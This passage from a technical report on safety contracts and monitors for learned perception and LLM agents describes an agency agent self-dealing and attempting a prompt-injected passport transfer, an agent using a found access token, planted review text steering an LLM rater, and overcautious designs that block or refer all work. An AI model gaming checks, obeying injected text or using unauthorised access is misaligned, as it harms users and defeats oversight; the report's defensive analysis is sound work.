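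With the sun at certain angles, the system failed in nearly normal light because glare hid the runway's reference points, but it worked at the same angles in dimmer light. A pilot therefore could not replace the contract with a rule to land only in good light. Somebody would have to measure the light and the sun's angle before each landing, and the contract's guarantee would depend on those measurements.

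The proof of safety requires the contract to contain every estimate, but this contract missed 7.6% of them. Engineers can at least calculate how many samples they need to measure that share. To know it to within ε with confidence 1 − δ, they need

n = ln(1/δ) / (2ε²)

For a 1% margin and 99.9% confidence, the formula requires about 34,500 images, and the researchers used 40,000. It assumes that these images come from the same distribution as those the aircraft will encounter. If the simulator never produces a dirty lens, more simulated images will not help. Li and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and call for methods that detect changes in the distribution.

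Even on real images, an average error rate can be misleading. Suppose a network is wrong about 2% of bright images and 20% of dark ones, and 90% of the test images are bright. The measured error rate is 3.8%, but it would be 20% if every image were dark. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) addresses this by splitting TaxiNet's images into bright and dark sets and modelling the errors in each separately.

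### What a monitor can observe

In a simulator, engineers know the vehicle's true position and can check every estimate against the contract. A car on the road usually has no such reference, and if it did, it would not need the estimate. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey, argues that checks before deployment are often not enough for systems that rely on learned perception. Monitors therefore look for indirect signs of error during operation:

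| Sign | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Two sensors disagree | A camera misses a person whom a laser scanner detects | Both miss a glass door |
| The image is unlike the training images | Snow confuses a network that learned from summer images | The network misreads an ordinary scene |
| The estimate changes impossibly fast | An obstacle appears to jump 3 m in a tenth of a second | An error that stays constant or grows slowly |
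| The network's confidence is low | The image is blurred | The network is confident but wrong |

These signs are only indirect evidence of an error, and each can appear when nothing is wrong. For example, ispace's lander rejected a correct reading because two instruments disagreed. Even a real error may be harmless. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) argues that a monitor should ideally intervene only when a misperception is hazardous, because unnecessary interventions make the system less available.

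A monitor that checks ten images a second and wrongly rejects one in a thousand will raise a false alarm every 100 seconds on average. Its designers could make it wait for three rejections in a row before raising an alarm, but this would add 0.2 seconds to the response. The warehouse robot would travel another 0.30 m in that time, so the filter's braking distance would have to increase.

A system can also use a contract in reverse, by working out which true states could have produced an estimate and acting as if the most dangerous of them were true. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, tested this on simulated cars that follow another vehicle and keep to their lane. They combined three roads, six kinds of weather and three steering controllers into 54 scenarios. The car was safe in all 54 with perfect perception, but with the real perception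 software it crashed or left its lane in the 45 that had fog or rain. The correction made 33 of these 45 safe, and the car took only 2.8% longer on average than with perfect perception.

In the other 12 scenarios, the true state was sometimes outside the predicted set. A network trained on about 5,000 examples predicted these sets, which contained the true state 91.2% of the time in a separate test. The correction's success also depended on the controller. With the same perception software, it worked in all 15 unsafe scenarios with one steering method but in only six with another. A team that changed the controller would have to test the correction again.

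*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) instead uses calibration data to predict a set of possible states, and allows only actions that are safe for all of them. Its guarantee applies to each step separately, so it does not directly give the probability that a whole journey is safe. If each set had a 99% chance of containing the true state and misses were independent, there would be about an 18% chance of at least one miss in 20 steps.

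Rare errors are hard to include in such sets. The TaxiNet data in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) include 2,101 images in which the aircraft pointed left, and the network classified none of them as pointing right. A model that copies this rate assigns the mistake zero probability, but by the 3/n rule it could still happen as often as about once in 700 images. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) instead gives the shield a range for each error rate, based on the amount of data.

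An attacker can also cause errors that do not appear in ordinary test data. *GUARDIAN* (Rober, Rose and How, 2026) defends a simulated taxiing aircraft against small changes to its camera images. Its filter calculates limits on the network's estimates across all images that differ from the received one by up to a fixed amount per pixel. It then widens those limits by the network's largest error on unaltered images. The filter replaces the controller's command if that command could be unsafe for any position within the widened limits.

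An attack drove the unprotected aircraft off the runway, but the aircraft with the filter stayed on. Each calculation took about 0.03 seconds, well within the 0.1-second control cycle. But the network's images had only 128 pixels (8 × 16), compared with 72,000 for TaxiNet. The guarantee also depends on the two limits the engineers supply, and a shadow across the taxiway could change some pixels by more than the filter allows for.

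### Switching to a simpler controller

When a monitor raises an alarm, the system needs a safe response. The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, provides a second controller. The system normally runs on an advanced controller that is too complicated to verify. A decision module tracks the system's state and, if necessary, switches to a simple baseline controller that engineers have verified. Unlike a safety filter, which changes individual commands, a Simplex system replaces the controller.

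The decision module has to switch to the baseline controller while that controller can still prevent an accident. Suppose the warehouse robot's baseline controller only brakes, and the decision module checks the measured distance every 0.1 seconds. The robot needs 1.00 m to stop, including the allowances for delay and range error, and it can travel 0.15 m before the next check. The module therefore has to switch if the measured distance is below 1.15 m.

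The baseline controller's guarantee of a safe stop depends on new assumptions that the decision module has accurate data, the switch works, and the controller can recover from whatever state it takes over. For a robot on a slippery floor, the 1.15 m limit would be too short even if all the software worked.

Simplex helps most when the advanced controller makes a bad decision from good data. If perception fails, the decision module may not detect that it needs to switch. A car whose network misses a pedestrian gets no protection from a decision module and a baseline controller that use the same network. Giving both a separate laser scanner would help if the scanner works in the same rain and darkness. Ingenuity's fallback landing lacked this independence.

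Designers also have to decide when to switch back to the advanced controller. If the baseline controller slows the robot and the alarm clears, the advanced controller may speed the robot up and trigger the alarm again. Waiting until the alarm has been off for several seconds reduces this problem but makes the robot slower.

For TaxiNet, Păsăreanu and colleagues describe a simpler response without a second controller. The system checks each image against rules extracted from the network, and 82.1% of the test images pass. If an image fails, the system takes another, and after a set number of consecutive failures it stops or enters another fail-safe state. If the limit is three and failures are independent, three images in a row would fail 0.6% of the time (0.179³). Low sun could make many consecutive images fail, so the real figure could be much higher. The aircraft keeps moving while the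 system waits for a usable image, so engineers must choose a limit that leaves enough room to stop.

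## Contracts for LLM agents

A perception contract compares a network's estimate with a vehicle's true position. An LLM agent's output has no comparable reference, because no formula determines whether an email or a travel plan is what the user wanted. Engineers can still write contracts about an agent's actions, such as how much it spends and who receives its messages.

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) applies contracts to an agent's sequence of tool calls. In its refund example, the contract assumes that a policy service provides valid authorisation information, and it guarantees that the agent refunds only within the authorised limit. Software can check the calls against this contract while the agent works, but the policy service also needs checking. If it wrongly reported a limit of $800 instead of $80, the assumption would be false, so an $800 refund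 would not violate the contract.

Three other 2026 proposals offer different kinds of guarantee. Bensalem and colleagues propose separate layers to check an agent's plan, surroundings and movements. *Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026) proposes rules that a monitor checks throughout a session, and the agent may briefly break some of them. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) would require an agent to prove that each action keeps to an agreement before the action can run.

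| Proposal | Main assumptions | Guarantee | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bensalem and colleagues | An authorised person made the request, and each layer can rely on the one before | The plan, conditions and movements are all safe, with an estimated probability | Three layers, before and during the task |
| Bhardwaj | The session starts correctly, and other software measures the agent's behaviour accurately | The agent keeps hard rules and recovers from breaking soft ones, with probability at least p | A monitor, at every step |
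| Ciliberto and colleagues | Engineers have described the tools correctly, and the agent cannot bypass the check | The agreed constraints hold at every moment | A proof checker, before every tool call |

### The care robot's three layers

The user layer would reject a plan if it left out bringing water to residents who need it, or if it took the care robot through a bathroom with its cameras on. The robot sets off once the operational layer has ruled out Room 15.

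While the robot is on its way to Room 12, a resident steps into the corridor, and the functional layer stops the robot. The same layer limits the force of the robot's arm when it hands over the water. In Room 18, somebody has moved the furniture, so the robot cannot reach the delivery point. The functional layer reports the problem to the operational layer with an updated map, and the user layer can then produce a new plan.

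The probability that all three guarantees hold is

P(safe) = P(U) × P(O given U) × P(F given U and O)

U, O and F are the events that the user, operational and functional layers meet their guarantees. Like the exact formula for joint misses, this formula doesn't assume that the layers are independent. With Bensalem and colleagues' illustrative values, it gives 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96 = 0.857, so about one task in seven would break at least one guarantee.

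Engineers who don't know the conditional probabilities can still calculate a lower bound on safety from each layer's separate success rate. In the example, these rates are 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92. The failure rates add up to 0.23, so the robot is safe at least 77% of the time, no matter how the failures overlap.

Some of the paper's other figures are wrong. It takes this minimum, adds the chances that two layers fail together, and presents the result, 0.830, as a better minimum. The result is actually a maximum, and it is higher than the 0.826 that the paper gives as an exact value. That value also conflicts with 0.857, which is supposed to be exact for the same robot. These mistakes don't affect the formula above, but a company that treated 0.830 as a minimum could overstate its robot's safety.

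### Whether three layers are necessary

Bensalem and colleagues argue that a safe design needs at least three layers because the information for the three checks arrives at different times. The robot has the caregiver's instructions before it sets off, but it needs current data to find out that Room 15 is in use, and nobody can be sure that it will avoid a collision until it is moving.

This is a good argument against checking only the plan, but a weaker one for the claim that three layers are necessary. The proof starts by requiring a design to check the plan before the robot observes anything, check the conditions using live data, and check the movement as it happens. Any design that meets these requirements has three stages almost by definition. Even a single program that did all three checks in turn would count as three layers with hidden boundaries under the proof. Hidden boundaries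 make it harder for an assessor to test each stage separately, which is a practical reason to make them visible.

The first requirement is also debatable. Bensalem and colleagues justify it on the grounds that physical actions are often irreversible, but a robot can usually look around without causing harm. If a resident falls asleep outside the scheduled rest period, a plan to wake her follows the house rules but probably not the caregiver's intent, and a check before the robot sets off could not reveal the problem. The third layer also fits some agents badly, since an agent that only handles email has no continuous movement to control.

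### Estimating probabilities and tolerating small violations

Nobody yet has a reliable way to estimate the three probabilities for an LLM agent. Standard statistical methods assume independent trials, but each step an agent takes depends on the steps before it. Several layers may also use the same language model and share its weaknesses. If the developer updates the model, the engineers have to measure everything again.

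Small errors in the estimates also accumulate. If each factor in the care-robot example could be wrong by two percentage points, the probability of a safe task could be from 0.80 to 0.91. Bensalem and colleagues therefore describe their formula as a target for certification and do not claim that anyone could use it to certify a robot today.

They also propose robust contracts, in which a small violation of an assumption weakens the guarantee by at most a proportionate amount. An ordinary contract guarantees nothing once its assumption is false. For the warehouse robot, a robust contract could guarantee that if the sensor's delay exceeds its limit by ε seconds, the robot needs at most 1.5ε metres more to stop, so an extra tenth of a second would add at most 15 cm.

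This works because engineers can measure time and distance. They have no comparable scale for instructions. "Visit Room 12" and "Visit Room 13" differ by one character but send the robot to different people. Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet found a suitable way to measure the distance between the meanings that language models handle.

### Hard and soft rules

Bhardwaj divides an agent's rules into hard rules, which it must never break, and soft rules, which it may break for a short time. For an agent that gives financial advice, a ban on revealing personal data is a hard rule, and a professional tone is a soft one. If the session starts under the required conditions, the agent satisfies its contract when both of these are true:

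- With probability at least p, it keeps every hard rule at every step.
- With probability at least p, whenever the share of soft rules it keeps falls below 1 − δ, that share returns to at least 1 − δ within k steps.

Suppose there are ten soft rules, δ is 0.1 and k is 3. The agent may break one soft rule for the whole session, because it still keeps 90% of them. If it breaks two, it has three steps to get back to keeping nine. Bensalem and colleagues describe δ as a measure of statistical confidence, but in Bhardwaj's definition it is the share of soft rules that the agent may break.

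Allowing recovery makes the contract much easier to satisfy. If an agent complies at each step with probability 0.99, independently of the other steps, it completes 100 steps without a lapse only 37% of the time. If it recovers from 95% of its lapses, the chance that it recovers from all of them is at least

1 − 100 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.95

Bhardwaj's claim that this raises compliance from 37% to 95% compares two different measures. The agent still has at least one lapse in 63% of sessions. That may be acceptable if the lapse is a rude sentence, but not if it is a leaked document, which nobody can take back. A company therefore has to be careful about which rules it makes soft.

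For agents that work in sequence, Bhardwaj multiplies the success rates of the agents and of the handovers between them, so five agents at 95% and four handovers at 98% give 71%. This assumes that one agent's success doesn't depend on what happened inside the others. Without that assumption, adding up the failure rates gives a minimum overall success rate of 67%. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) measures how the failures of combined agents depend on each other.

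### What the experiments found

Bhardwaj ran 1,980 sessions in four experiments. In the main one, seven language models gave financial advice in 420 sessions of six turns each. In half the sessions, the prompt included the contract's rules, a monitor checked each reply, and the model had one chance to rewrite a reply that broke a soft rule. The other half had neither the rules nor the monitor. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, judged the replies in both groups against the same rules.

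| Average over seven models | With the contract | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Hard rules kept | 97.3% | 96.1% |
| Soft rules kept | 82.9% | 98.2% |
| Soft violations per session | 6.15 | 0.10 |

The experiment doesn't support Bhardwaj's conclusion that contracts reveal violations that would otherwise go unnoticed, because the judge should also have found any such violations in the sessions without a contract. The contract may have made the agents break more soft rules, but it seems more likely that something in the evaluation affected the two groups differently. The figures imply that there were six soft rules, and GPT-5.2 broke almost exactly one per turn with hardly any variation between sessions, as if the same rule failed every time.

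Compliance with hard rules improved significantly for only two models, Mistral Large 3 (from 83.8% to 88.2%) and Claude Opus 4.6 (from 91.4% to 94.6%). The monitor recorded hard violations but did not correct them, so the improvement probably came from putting the rules in the prompt. These percentages aren't estimates of p, which requires a whole session without a hard violation. Mistral Large 3 averaged 4.2 hard violations per session even with the contract, so its p was probably low.

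The monitor depends on other software to determine whether a reply reveals personal data or has the right tone. It detected every violation in 200 synthetic scenarios, but Bhardwaj had supplied in advance the measurements that this software would normally produce. The result therefore shows that the monitor applies its rules correctly, but not how well a complete system would detect violations in real conversations. By default, the monitor reports soft violations without correcting them, so the company using it has to add a way to do that.

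The contracts also interfered with another safety layer, the harmful-content filter on Microsoft's Azure platform, where the agents ran. The filter relied on the assumption that text in legitimate sessions would not resemble harmful content. The contracts broke that assumption with terms such as "prohibited" and "violated constraints", and the filter blocked 40–60% of legitimate sessions. To accommodate the contracts, Bhardwaj reworded the rules and switched to a less restrictive filter, which weakened the existing protection.

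### Proofs before actions

Ciliberto and colleagues aim to prevent violations instead of detecting them. In their main example, a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The family cannot inspect the agency's agent, so the two sides sign a formal contract. The agent may commit at most €2,000, may send the passport only to the consulate, and may book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10. The ratings come from an agreed "expert", a language model with a fixed prompt.

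A program called the Airlock holds the passport and the agency's €300 fee. The agent can act on the outside world only by asking the Airlock to run a tool, and it must supply a proof with each request. The proofs are written in Lean, a language for mathematical arguments that a computer can check.

The Airlock itself determines what the agent must prove. It uses the contract's constraints C, the information the agent can see, and a model D of what the tool can do. D(i, s, s′) means that, with input i, the tool could take the system from state s to state s′. The agent has to prove that

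for every possible s, at least one s′ satisfies D(i, s, s′), and every such s′ satisfies C

A state s is possible if it satisfies C and matches what the agent can see. The states s′ include those that occur while the tool is running. The agent must show that at least one s′ exists, because otherwise a call the model did not cover would pass automatically.

In the example, the agency's agent tries to favour its own company:

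| Request | Result |
|---|---|
| Book Hotel Belvedere, which pays the agency a commission | Rejected, because the hotel has no rating |
| Ask the expert to rate it, then ask again for a better rating | 5 both times, because the Airlock reuses the recorded rating |
| Book Hotel Aurora, which the expert rated 8, for €900 | Accepted |
| Send the passport to an address in an email | Rejected, because the contract does not approve the recipient |
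| Collect the fee while the visa is pending | Rejected |
| Collect the fee after the bookings and visa are complete | The Airlock pays €300 |

The Airlock rejects the requests without having to recognise the commission or the prompt injection, because the agent cannot prove a false statement. After the €900 booking, the agent could prove that another booking capped at €1,100 stays within the budget, but not that one capped at €1,101 does.

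Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the constraints hold from the start of the contract until it closes, whatever the agent tries, as long as certain assumptions about the rest of the system are true. They formalised the framework in Lean 4 and published the code and proofs. The travel session is an illustration with simplified proofs, and it doesn't measure how often real agents would find the proofs they need or how long this would take.

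### From keeping a contract to being safe

The constraints apply to the Airlock's records, so the agent can keep the contract even when something goes wrong in the world. For example, the records might show that the family has spent €1,900 but omit an extra €200 that a hotel has charged. Ciliberto and colleagues therefore set out the other assumptions that have to hold, and want the parties to record who is responsible for each. The last column shows one way they could divide these responsibilities in the travel example.

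| What must be true | How it could fail | Who could answer for it |
|---|---|---|
| The checker accepts only valid proofs | A bug lets a false statement through | The checker's developers |
| The tool models include everything the tools can do | A hotel charges more than the agreed cap | The tool's developer and the booking service |
| The contract starts correctly, and the Airlock maintains it between requests | The Airlock acts too late to meet the 30-day deadline | The developer of the Airlock's control program |
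| The Airlock runs exactly the request that it checked | Somebody changes the amount after the check | The company that hosts the Airlock |
| The records describe the world correctly | The records include a booking that the hotel never made | The tool's developer and the booking service |
| Keeping the constraints is enough to protect the parties | The family forgot to require a refundable booking | The family and the agency |
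| The agent cannot act outside the Airlock | It finds a saved payment password | The company that hosts the Airlock |

Isolating the agent makes the other assumptions easier to check. If the agent can act only through the Airlock, engineers can analyse each tool once and reuse the result for any agent. If it has another route, such as the access token that PocketOS's agent found, the tool models must include everything an agent could do through that route. The agent might then be unable to prove that any request is safe.

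The expert is a weak point in the travel contract because the parties agree to treat its rating as true. The expert is a language model that reads reviews, so a hotel could plant a review that instructs it to give a 9. The agent could then prove that the contract allows the booking, and every formal guarantee would hold. But the constraint protects the family from bad hotels only on the assumption that ratings reflect the hotels' quality, which the planted review would make false.

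### Vague intent, wrong models, delay and lost usefulness

People often cannot state what they want precisely enough for a contract. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest using reviewed templates for common tasks and experts for matters of judgement. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) proposes contracts that accept a range of outcomes, including declining to answer or referring the request to someone else. This gives an agent a safe option when a request is unclear, but an agent that referred everything to a person could satisfy such a contract without doing any work. Bensalem and colleagues consider translating informal intent into checkable rules an open problem. For now, contracts seem better suited to limits on money and access than to a goal such as a pleasant holiday.

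A tool model can also be wrong. Ciliberto and colleagues reply that it can include outcomes that never happen, as long as it includes every outcome that can. They also propose reusable modules that combine a tool with its model and proofs, so developers don't have to repeat the analysis for each contract. Reuse justifies a more careful review, but an error in a popular payment module would affect every contract that used it. Developers also have to check that modules work together, since a hotel might collect an earlier payment while the agent is making another booking.

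Checks also take time. A delay of a few seconds would not matter for a hotel booking, but it would for a robot about to hit someone. Bensalem and colleagues limit their proposal to agents whose planning takes longer than the checks. Bhardwaj measured a delay of less than 10 milliseconds per action, not counting the time a language model would need to judge each reply. In Ciliberto and colleagues' design, finding a proof may be slow, but checking it is usually quick. The Airlock meanwhile keeps maintaining the contract, and the proof must cover anything that could change before the action runs.

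The last objection is that a safe agent may not be useful. Bensalem and colleagues accept that a layer could meet its safety guarantee by blocking everything. They point to VeriGuard, a system that nearly eliminated successful attacks without greatly reducing the number of tasks the agent completed, but they have no general theory of this trade-off. Ciliberto and colleagues argue that their agent has more freedom than one with a fixed list of permitted actions, because it may take any action it can prove safe. The amount of freedom depends on the tool models. If a model allowed a hotel to add an unlimited fee, the agent could not prove that any booking stayed within the budget.

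### A contract for an agent that deletes files

Suppose a company uses an agent to free up space on a shared drive, under a contract of the kind that Ciliberto and colleagues propose. The only constraint is that every file the agent has deleted must have a backup:

Deleted ⊆ BackedUp

In their model of the deletion tool, the engineers assume that deleting a file f adds f to Deleted and changes nothing else. The agent then only has to prove that f is in BackedUp, which it can do by checking the list of backups.

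The agent finds an old video on the list, supplies a correct proof and deletes the video. The storage service also deletes the video's backups, as Railway's documentation warned about volumes in the PocketOS case. The contract was meant to guarantee that the company could recover every deleted file, but it relied on the false assumption that deletion leaves backups alone. The constraint doesn't mention this assumption because the engineers made it when they wrote "changes nothing else" in the tool model.

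The next request could be worse, because the updated list shows that the video has no backup, so no possible state both satisfies the constraint and matches what the agent can see. Any statement about every possible state is automatically true when there are none. The agent could therefore prove that it may delete any file, including one that never had a backup. To prevent this, the engineers should make the Airlock end the contract whenever its records show a broken constraint.

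They should also correct the tool model so that deleting f removes f from BackedUp. The agent then can't prove that any deletion is allowed, which is inconvenient but correct, because none of the company's backups would survive a deletion. The company could keep copies with a separate storage service that the agent cannot access, and count only those as backups. To check the new assumption that these copies survive deletions, an engineer could delete a test file every week and try to restore it.
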